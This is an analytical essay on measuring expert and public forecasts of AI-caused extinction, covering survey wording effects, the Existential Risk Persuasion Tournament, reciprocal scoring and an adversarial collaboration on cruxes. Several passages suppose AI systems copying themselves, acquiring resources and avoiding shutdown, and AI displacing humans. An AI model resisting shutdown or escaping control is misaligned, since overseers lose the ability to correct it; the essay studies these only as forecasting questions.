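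A form that asks for a percentage provides anchors even if it gives no examples. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, tells respondents that 100% means certain, 50% means equally likely either way, and 0% means that the event will certainly never happen. It describes the ranges above and below 50% only as more or less likely than not. These instructions are careful and clear, but they don't help someone who thinks the chance is one in a million decide what to enter.

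Such a person also has very little space. On a line 10 centimetres long that runs from 0 to 100%, everything below 1% has to fit into the first millimetre. A logarithmic scale gives the same space to each factor of ten. *The Improbability Scale* defines one with the formula

IS = −log₁₀(p)

where p is the probability. An event that is certain scores 0, a probability of 1 in 10 scores 1, 1 in 100 scores 2, and so on. The table puts the public's four medians on both scales, with two everyday comparisons.

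| Event | Probability | Distance from zero on a 10 cm line | Improbability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, asked as a percentage | 5% | 5 mm | 1.3 |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100, asked as a percentage | 2% | 2 mm | 1.7 |
| Your birthday is tomorrow | 1 in 365 | 0.3 mm | 2.6 |
| A person dies from lightning in their lifetime | 1 in 300,000 | 0.0003 mm | 5.5 |
| Human extinction by 2100, asked as "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 0.000007 mm | 7.2 |
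| AI-caused extinction by 2100, asked as "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | 0.000003 mm | 7.5 |

The change from 2% to 1 in 30 million covers only two millimetres on the 10-centimetre line, but it goes from 1.7 to 7.5 on the logarithmic scale. Someone who thinks of probability as a line from 0 to 100 could easily feel that both answers mean "close to zero".

Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a *New York Times* podcast how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low risk, and then suggested about 15%. That number is low on a scale whose middle is 50, but it is an enormous chance of everyone dying.

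A logarithmic form wouldn't be neutral either. In a comment on the institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), Stan Pinsent suggested asking people first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a narrower estimate. This would give small probabilities as much room as large ones. But including 1 in a billion among the options implies that it is a sensible answer, while ending the list at 1 in 100 implies that it isn't. Researchers have to choose some range, so they would need to try several and check whether the answers change.

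### Experts give different dates to similar questions

Wording also affects AI experts' answers, at least when the question is about dates. AI Impacts tested this in its 2023 survey of AI researchers. Half of the respondents saw "fixed-years" questions, which gave a number of years and asked for a probability, such as the chance that high-level machine intelligence will be feasible within 20 years. The other half saw "fixed-probabilities" questions, which gave a probability, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach that level.

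Both formats concern the same curve of probability over time. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 17 years must also think the chance within 20 years is at least 50%. But Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast, counting from 2023, reached 50% after 17 years (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (about 2057) in the fixed-years group. The headline date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups' forecasts.

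Tversky and Kahneman (1974) also tested this choice of format. They asked one group to estimate quantities, such as the flying distance from New Delhi to Peking, by naming values at fixed probabilities. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged how likely each one was to exceed the true value. The first group was overconfident, since events it gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. People who name a value may start from their best guess and adjust too little, while people who name a probability may start from fifty-fifty.

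This may be part of what happened in the AI survey, but it doesn't explain why asking about fixed years produced later dates. A pull towards fifty-fifty would lower someone's high probability for 40 years from now, which delays the forecast, but it would also raise their low probability for 10 years from now, which brings the forecast forward.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and nobody can check either forecast until machines reach the milestone or the dates pass.

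Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made a bigger difference. The question about high-level machine intelligence covers every task. Another question was about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. This gap is surprising because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was even wider in the 2022 survey, where the dates were 2060 and 2164.

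This experiment is less clean than the one on formats because more than the noun changed. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. They most often suggested computer and mathematical jobs, which are like their own. Thinking about particular hard cases may make the automation of all occupations seem further away. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or estimated when employers would actually replace people, although the question was about what would be feasible.

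Some of these readings are reasonable, so part of the 69-year gap may arise because the two questions differ in meaning. But if researchers had a settled view of when machines will be able to do all human work, such details would be unlikely to move it that far. Many of them probably work out a date on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

This matters for estimates of catastrophe because most of them depend on a date. One of AI Impacts' extinction questions set a deadline of 100 years, or 2123 for someone answering in 2023. A researcher who expects machines to match humans at everything in 2047 is considering 76 years in which things could go wrong before the deadline, while one who expects it in 2116 is considering seven. The same researcher might arrive at either date, depending on whether they had been thinking about tasks or jobs.

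Comparisons over time are more reliable than the dates themselves. A question format that skews the dates can still show whether forecasts have moved, as long as each survey uses the same format. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier. Even the format that produced later dates in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

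### Would experts' extinction estimates collapse too?

AI Impacts' three direct extinction questions differed in cause and deadline, but all asked for a percentage, so they can't show how researchers would answer if they had to use the form "1 in X" after reading about lightning. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried this with superforecasters or domain experts, but might later.

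There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters. Many experts on these risks had a number in mind before anyone asked them, and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, but think technical training might reduce it. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, and take this as a sign that further examples wouldn't lower the answers radically.

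That last argument is weak, because the researchers who had thought more about AI risk also answered in percentages. Their higher numbers don't show how they would answer in another format. A smaller effect on experts could also still be very large. If the change in format and examples divided their answers by 600, instead of by 600,000 as it did for the public, a median of 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

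The effect would probably vary between researchers. Someone who wrote 2% to mean "small, but I wouldn't rule it out" might easily write "1 in 30 million" after reading a sentence about lightning, but a researcher who has concluded after years of argument that the risk is 30% wouldn't. In the AI Impacts survey, 53% of respondents gave less than 10% to the question about future AI advances. If all of them moved to one in a million and nobody else moved, the median would fall from 5% to one in a million, but the mean would fall only from 16.2% to a little over 13%, and 47% of respondents would still give at least 10%. So the much-quoted median of 5% is the figure most sensitive to a change of format, and the finding that a large minority see a serious risk is the one most likely to hold.

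These experiments don't show whether the true risk is high or low. People gave smaller numbers after seeing examples of rare events, but those numbers aren't necessarily more accurate. To find out which format gives the most accurate answers, researchers need to test the formats on events whose probabilities they already know. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, is leading an experiment of this kind. Karger said that the first few hundred participants were more accurate with some formats than with others, but he didn't yet know whether the result would hold up. The institute also planned to test whether top forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether it helps to ask only if a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

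Even a format that works well for lightning might not work for AI, because last year's lightning deaths are a good guide to this year's, while AI extinction has no such record. Karger hopes to approach the problem in steps, for instance by asking how likely lightning is to kill a random person 50 years from now, when past deaths are still informative but technology may have changed the odds. If one format keeps producing better answers as the questions get harder, that would be a reason to trust it on extinction, though assuming it still works there would be a guess.

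## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers spent about 15 minutes on the AI Impacts survey, and members of the public gave very different answers when the form changed. Both problems might shrink if people had more time, more skill and a reason to be accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which paid experts and superforecasters to forecast the same disasters, explain their reasoning and try to change each other's minds. After four months, the two groups' typical estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction still differed by a factor of about eight.

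### Participants, stages and pay

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. In the institute's posts, Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 and 89. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on subjects such as nuclear war, biological risks and climate change.

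The superforecasters had proved their accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. Around 500 people applied to take part as experts, and analysts judged who qualified from their publications and work history. Karger, who helped run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a convenience sample, so they don't represent experts in general. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A difference between the two groups' forecasts could therefore come from the experts' knowledge or from their involvement in effective altruism.

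People in each group also chose whether to take part. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't participate because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing a risk than forecasting it.

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and promised a training module that had improved people's forecasts in a randomised trial.

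The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They kept the usual 10% threshold for a catastrophe and counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answer a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on topics such as spending on AI training.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. The organisers then put experts and superforecasters in separate teams, which discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants wrote explanations, or "rationales", at every stage, and produced more than five million words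 in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

The background material included earlier estimates of the same risks, which may have anchored participants' own forecasts. Participants also discussed the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known personal estimates. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's figures as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence.

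### The medians of October 2022

The table gives the final median forecasts, as Hadshar reports them.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

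Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They might give quite different numbers now.

The superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2030 is 0.0001%, or one in a million. Since they could give such a small number as a percentage, their answers are less likely to fall sharply under a "1 in X" format, as the public's did.

They also seem to have distinguished carefully between events. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 4% for nuclear weapons, nearly twice the figure for AI, but their median for extinction was 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI. This pattern makes sense if they thought that a nuclear war would leave many survivors, while an AI system with the goal of eliminating humans might continue until no one was left. Forecasters who used one small number to mean "unlikely but worrying" wouldn't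 have produced this pattern.

Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. So the two groups disagreed mostly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, and much less about how bad it would get.

The college graduates first gave a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI, which falls between the superforecasters' and experts' medians for 2100. Karger at first wondered whether those two groups had taught him anything that random people on the internet couldn't. But the graduates hadn't had to defend their number, and they gave a different one when asked for it in another form.

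### How to reward a forecast about 2100

The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. A promise of $10 in 2100 would give forecasters little incentive, so for the long-range questions they used intersubjective scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's answers.

Suppose the organisers ask Ana and Ben for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and offer a prize to whoever comes closer to the median answer of a panel of good forecasters. Neither can see the panel's answers. Ana says 2% and Ben says 8%. The panel's median is 3%, so Ana is off by one percentage point and Ben by five. Ana wins, and the organisers can pay her that week.

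This gives Ana a reason to study the subject if she thinks the panel members are careful and well informed. She can't ask them what they think, so she has to look at the evidence and predict what careful people would conclude from it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) call a version of this "reciprocal scoring" because the forecasters predict each other's forecasts.

They tested it on questions that would soon have answers. They randomly assigned about 1,500 members of the public to three groups. One group just gave its opinions, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the third for being close to superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one.

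That is good evidence for the method on questions like these, where superforecasters are known to be accurate. Anyone who predicts an accurate panel well will also be close to the truth. But nobody knows whether superforecasters are accurate about 2100. If they are wrong by a factor of ten, the people who predict them best will be too.

A more basic objection is that the method rewards people for guessing the panel's answer. Suppose Ana studies the evidence and concludes that the risk is 20%, but she knows that the panel is sceptical and will probably say 1%. To win the prize she should say 1%, so her answer would measure what she expects from the panel instead of her own view of the risk. Karger accepts that the choice of panel is crucial. He says that someone who had to predict the views of a random stranger in New York on a complex topic might just answer 50%.

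The tournament dealt with this by asking participants for their own forecast and, separately, for predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. Participants could earn money only from the predictions about others. The medians in the table come from people's own forecasts, so they avoid the objection, but nobody was paid directly for them. Hadshar lists the incentives as an advantage over ordinary surveys. For these medians the advantage is only indirect, in that trying to predict others made people think about the question, which may have improved their own forecasts.

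The institute later conflated the two kinds of number. In 2025 its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that answers repeated surveys about AI, considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

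A predicted vote share is a forecast of how the panel will vote, not the probability of a scenario. Suppose Carla is certain that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. She answers 23%, although she is sure that another scenario will get more votes. Dev thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. The share he expects on average is also 23%, but if he gives the most likely share, he will answer 0%. Only Dev's average is a probability of rapid progress, and readers can't tell from the survey how many respondents thought like him and how many like Carla.

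Critics pointed this out, and institute staff at first defended the wording as a normal use of intersubjective scoring. In December 2025 the institute changed its report, which now gives the figure as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The sentence most readers would remember had misdescribed the survey data, which didn't change.

### Four months of argument

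Morris writes that the organisers expected forecasters to respond to each other's arguments and "eventually converge on similar probabilities". The prizes for useful explanations were meant to help. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

In the first stage, when everyone forecast alone, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. By the end, it was 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell only from 12 to 8, because the superforecasters also lowered their estimate. If each group had persuaded the other, one would expect the superforecasters' estimate to have risen.

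Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. The change is statistically significant by a standard test, but that test assumes independent forecasts, and these people had spent months in teams. News about AI safety during the tournament, rather than the superforecasters, could also have reassured the experts.

Dropouts are another problem. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the expert median would fall even if nobody changed their mind. Karger thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much, so the final medians are close to what the full group would have given. That may be right, but it is hard to check without later forecasts from the people who left.

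Outside reviewers also wanted more statistical work. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released their reviews as *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). After a journal published a version of the tournament report, The Unjournal used the AI model Claude to compare the versions with the reviewers' suggestions. According to this comparison, some changes might reflect the reviews, but the authors hadn't taken up several major suggestions, including requests for further statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal noted that Claude or the reviewers could be mistaken, and invited the authors to respond.

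Participants also complained, mostly that the discussions were shallow. One, in a comment on the institute's announcement, described spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous and left notes that often looked hasty. Another participant wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements, and doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

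Karger read the discussions as they happened and agrees that the quality varied. He says some were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". But he points out that critics can always say participants should have thought for longer, and that the tournament got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of these risks. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

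Shallow engagement probably explains some of the failure to converge, but it can't easily explain why the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts either. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up in which people debated only AI, and in more depth. It took the results as moderate evidence that shallow engagement was not the main cause.

The written rationales suggest that many participants had reasons for their numbers. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. They also expected governments to regulate dangerous systems and companies to keep AI away from critical infrastructure. The more worried participants replied that AI might have many ways to cause a disaster and would only need to succeed once, and that people would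 hand over critical systems because doing so would be much more efficient.

The groups' economic forecasts fit these arguments. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The groups were much closer on when advanced AI would arrive, with a median of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave lower risk estimates because they expected society to absorb advanced AI more slowly and with more control, not because they thought it was centuries away.

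An estimate that someone keeps through months of criticism, and that fits their other forecasts, looks much more like a settled belief than one that changes when a form mentions lightning. But someone who held an estimate out of loyalty to a group would be just as likely to keep it through criticism.

### People who worried about one risk worried about others

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. These dangers look quite different, and knowing a lot about machine learning shouldn't raise anyone's estimate for nuclear war. Each person's estimate for AI may therefore partly measure a general view of how fragile the world is.

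Such a view could be correct, since the same weak governments and hostile great powers could make all these risks worse. Someone might also expect AI to help people build pathogens and to destabilise nuclear deterrence, so a single belief about AI would raise all three estimates. Karger thinks the tournament can't distinguish these possibilities from plain optimism and pessimism.

Another possible explanation for the gap between experts and superforecasters is that some people give higher numbers for any unlikely event. The forecasts of natural disasters are evidence against this. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes such as asteroids and volcanoes at about 0.004%, and experts who inflated every small probability should have inflated this one too. But forecasters can calculate a rate from the long record of asteroid impacts, so people may inflate small probabilities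 only when they have no such record.

The people who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of risk themselves. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among experts, the top fifth gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, this would be a reason to trust the lower numbers. Hadshar reports some evidence of such a link for short-range questions, but none for long-range ones. The top fifth of experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting each other, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years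 discussing forecasts together, so they could predict each other well without special knowledge of AI.

Part of the correlation may also come from how people guess others' views. People who don't know what others think often start from their own opinion. If most participants give low estimates, those with low estimates will then predict the majority well, while those with high estimates will guess too high and lose points. This would produce the same correlation whichever side was right about AI.

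### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Their own forecasts were especially extreme for the distant future, but not for the near future.

The authors use both findings to explain why months of argument changed so little. If the participants had been Bayesian agents, who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability whenever new evidence comes in, it would be puzzling that they learned so little from each other. It is less puzzling if they had "bounded rationality", meaning that they had limited time and attention and tended to look for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. The prospect of being proved wrong usually keeps this tendency in check, because a forecaster who exaggerates about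 next year risks embarrassment, but that risk is absent for forecasts about 2100.

The finding about other people's forecasts is the better evidence for this. What others think is a matter of fact, and participants had months of discussion in which to learn it. Someone who still overestimates others' worry has probably paid more attention to people who agree with them. But a person can badly misjudge how many people agree with them and still be right about AI.

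The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because a reasonable person who believes in AI risk would also produce it. Most arguments for catastrophe concern systems much more capable than those of 2022, so someone who accepts these arguments should expect a few fairly ordinary years followed by great danger. Karger makes a similar point when he says that a flat line and the start of an exponential curve are hard to tell apart. Participants with high and low estimates of AI risk gave surprisingly similar answers to the short-range questions. Checking those answers against what happened can't settle the argument either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

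Two people who disagree can both rationally keep their estimates if each has a decent reason to discount the other's judgement, because the disagreement is then only weak evidence. An expert could reasonably think that a good record of forecasting elections and gold prices is little guide to how well someone can forecast a new technology, and a superforecaster could reasonably think that people who choose to study a danger are the people who already feared it. Both should still respond to new arguments, but many of the experts had worked on these subjects for years and had probably already heard most of the objections.

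So bounded rationality is plausibly part of the explanation, and it probably applies to sceptics too, since they also didn't move much. Forecasts of nuclear war could help show how much it explains, because few people expect that danger to grow exponentially. If the people most worried about nuclear war also gave extreme answers only for distant dates, lack of feedback would explain the pattern better than the theory that forecasters worried about AI hold about how the technology will develop.

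## Structured disputes and the choice of reference class

After a tournament in which neither side moved the other much, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In this format, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that two small groups argued only about AI for eight weeks and ended nearly as far apart as they began.

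### Eight weeks on one question

The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of them. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the two groups' medians don't represent superforecasters or experts in general.

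Every participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the human population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Moderators ran about 35 video calls of an hour each, in which one person from each side tried to summarise the other's views and find the source of their disagreement.

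| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics did little to cause even the small fall in the concerned group's median. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

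The groups' median probabilities of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% and 32%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem either, because each side could list most of the other's best arguments at the end of the project. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the first claim on the group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

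People who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects often keep their views too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done so, about 34% reported some change of belief on either side, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a bigger question. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

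A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to make a difference. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a "value of information", which is the amount by which a person expects their logarithmic score on the big question to improve once they know the answer to the crux. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is the expected gain from forecasting q instead of p when q is the better-informed probability.

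In their example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. If it didn't, she would have to lower her estimate to 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0080 for the first outcome and 0.0027 for the second, so the crux is worth 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her. The crux is therefore worth about 2% as much as certainty, which was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

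Many questions had no value to participants because the answers would not change their forecasts. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's data files for the study, a sceptic called Eve gives a 3% chance of catastrophe and would still give 3% after a wave of deadly AI-assisted cyberattacks. The median person in each group also saw no value in knowing whether US economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

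### Why the best crux closes only 5% of the gap

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, using the aliases Blake for the sceptic and Yael for the concerned participant.

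| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The method uses a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, about 22%. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement with logarithmic scores.

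The reduction is small partly because nobody can consistently expect to be persuaded. Yael's two possible future estimates average out to her present one, and Blake hardly moves in either case. If the pair used Yael's own 31.5% for the crux, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points. It shrinks only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does. If the testers find these abilities, the gap will grow in percentage points. The two will come closer only if years pass without the abilities appearing and Yael becomes less worried.

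Sceptics also can't consistently think they are likely to become much more worried. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can give at most a 10% chance of later rising to 1%. One sceptic noticed a similar problem during the project. They had put the risk at 0.000001%, but realised there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards. That meant the estimate was already too low, so they multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again after arguing "over the appropriate number of zeroes". The number was clearly not a settled credence, though every version of it means "almost impossible".

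The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. Several surprises together could have a larger effect, but the institute didn't ask about combinations. The answers to individual cruxes are also unstable. Concerned participants considered a scenario in which AI kills people in two separate and escalating incidents by 2030. Their median probability of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37% after ten minutes of thought and 17% after an hour. Some of them had presumably come to think that early disasters would provoke a strong response.

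### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
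| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the total.)

Widening the set of outcomes and extending the period had different effects on the disagreement. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times the sceptics', though the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then cut the gap to 10 points.

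The date matters so much because the groups expect AI to take over at very different speeds. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90%, the concerned group at 88%). But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems.

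A person's estimate of the risk by 2100 therefore depends on both how dangerous they think AI is and how soon they expect it to displace humans. Suppose two people both think there is a 30% chance that AI ends badly once it displaces humans. If one is sure the displacement will happen in 2045 and the other in 2450, the first may say 30% for this century and the second close to zero. A reader who sees only those two figures would wrongly conclude that the second person thinks AI is safe. Several of the sceptics said that even their own low estimates were high enough to worry them.

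Still, the sceptics' 30% over a thousand years doesn't show agreement about extinction, because much of it could come from outcomes that people survive. Their median for 2100 was 4% for a large drop in wellbeing through human misuse of AI, but 0.02% for AI deliberately causing extinction. Nobody has a record of accuracy on forecasts that run to 3023, either.

### One case, many reference classes

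The disagreement about speed stems from a disagreement about what to compare AI with. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a reference class of past cases, and then adjust it. But every case belongs to many classes. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which all have different death rates. An insurer can look for 60-year-old smokers who run marathons, but each added detail leaves fewer people to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is especially bad for AI catastrophe, which has no past cases of its own.

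The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group tended to start from what happened when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents and drove many large mammals to extinction. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will keep living safely beside something smarter than they are.

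A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can turn such comparisons into rough probabilities. If an event has happened in s of n past cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for the next case. The table shows the results for both starting points and for a third class, technologies that transformed society.

| Reference class | Cases | Ended in extinction | Starting number |
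|---|---|---|---|
| Periods of 77 years (2023 to 2100) in 300,000 years of human history | about 3,900 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Transformative technologies, if there have been 24 | 24 | 0 | 4% |
| Other human species that lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens*, counting four | 4 | 4 | 83% |

The highest starting number is about 3,000 times the lowest, before any adjustment for how AI works. The sceptics' final median is close to the number in the first row, and the concerned group's median lies between those in the second and third, although the participants didn't calculate their estimates this way.

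Each class has an obvious weakness. The survival record comes almost entirely from centuries in which nobody had a technology that could kill everyone, and if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to observe the record. The number for technologies depends on what counts as a technology, and it falls from 4% to 0.1% if the list has a thousand inventions instead of 24. Sceptics can also cite the Y2K computer bug as a feared disaster that never came, while others can cite the Industrial Revolution as a case of technology transforming the world.

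The comparison with other species has the most serious problems. It has only four cases, and *Homo sapiens* may not have caused all four extinctions. Most mammal species are still alive, so a class of all mammals would give a much lower number. Blake asked who would ever bother to hunt down every last cockroach. The comparison also provides no information about dates, because these extinctions took far longer than 77 years. The choice of class clearly influenced at least one concerned participant, who lowered an estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* and other human species was less bleak than they had thought.

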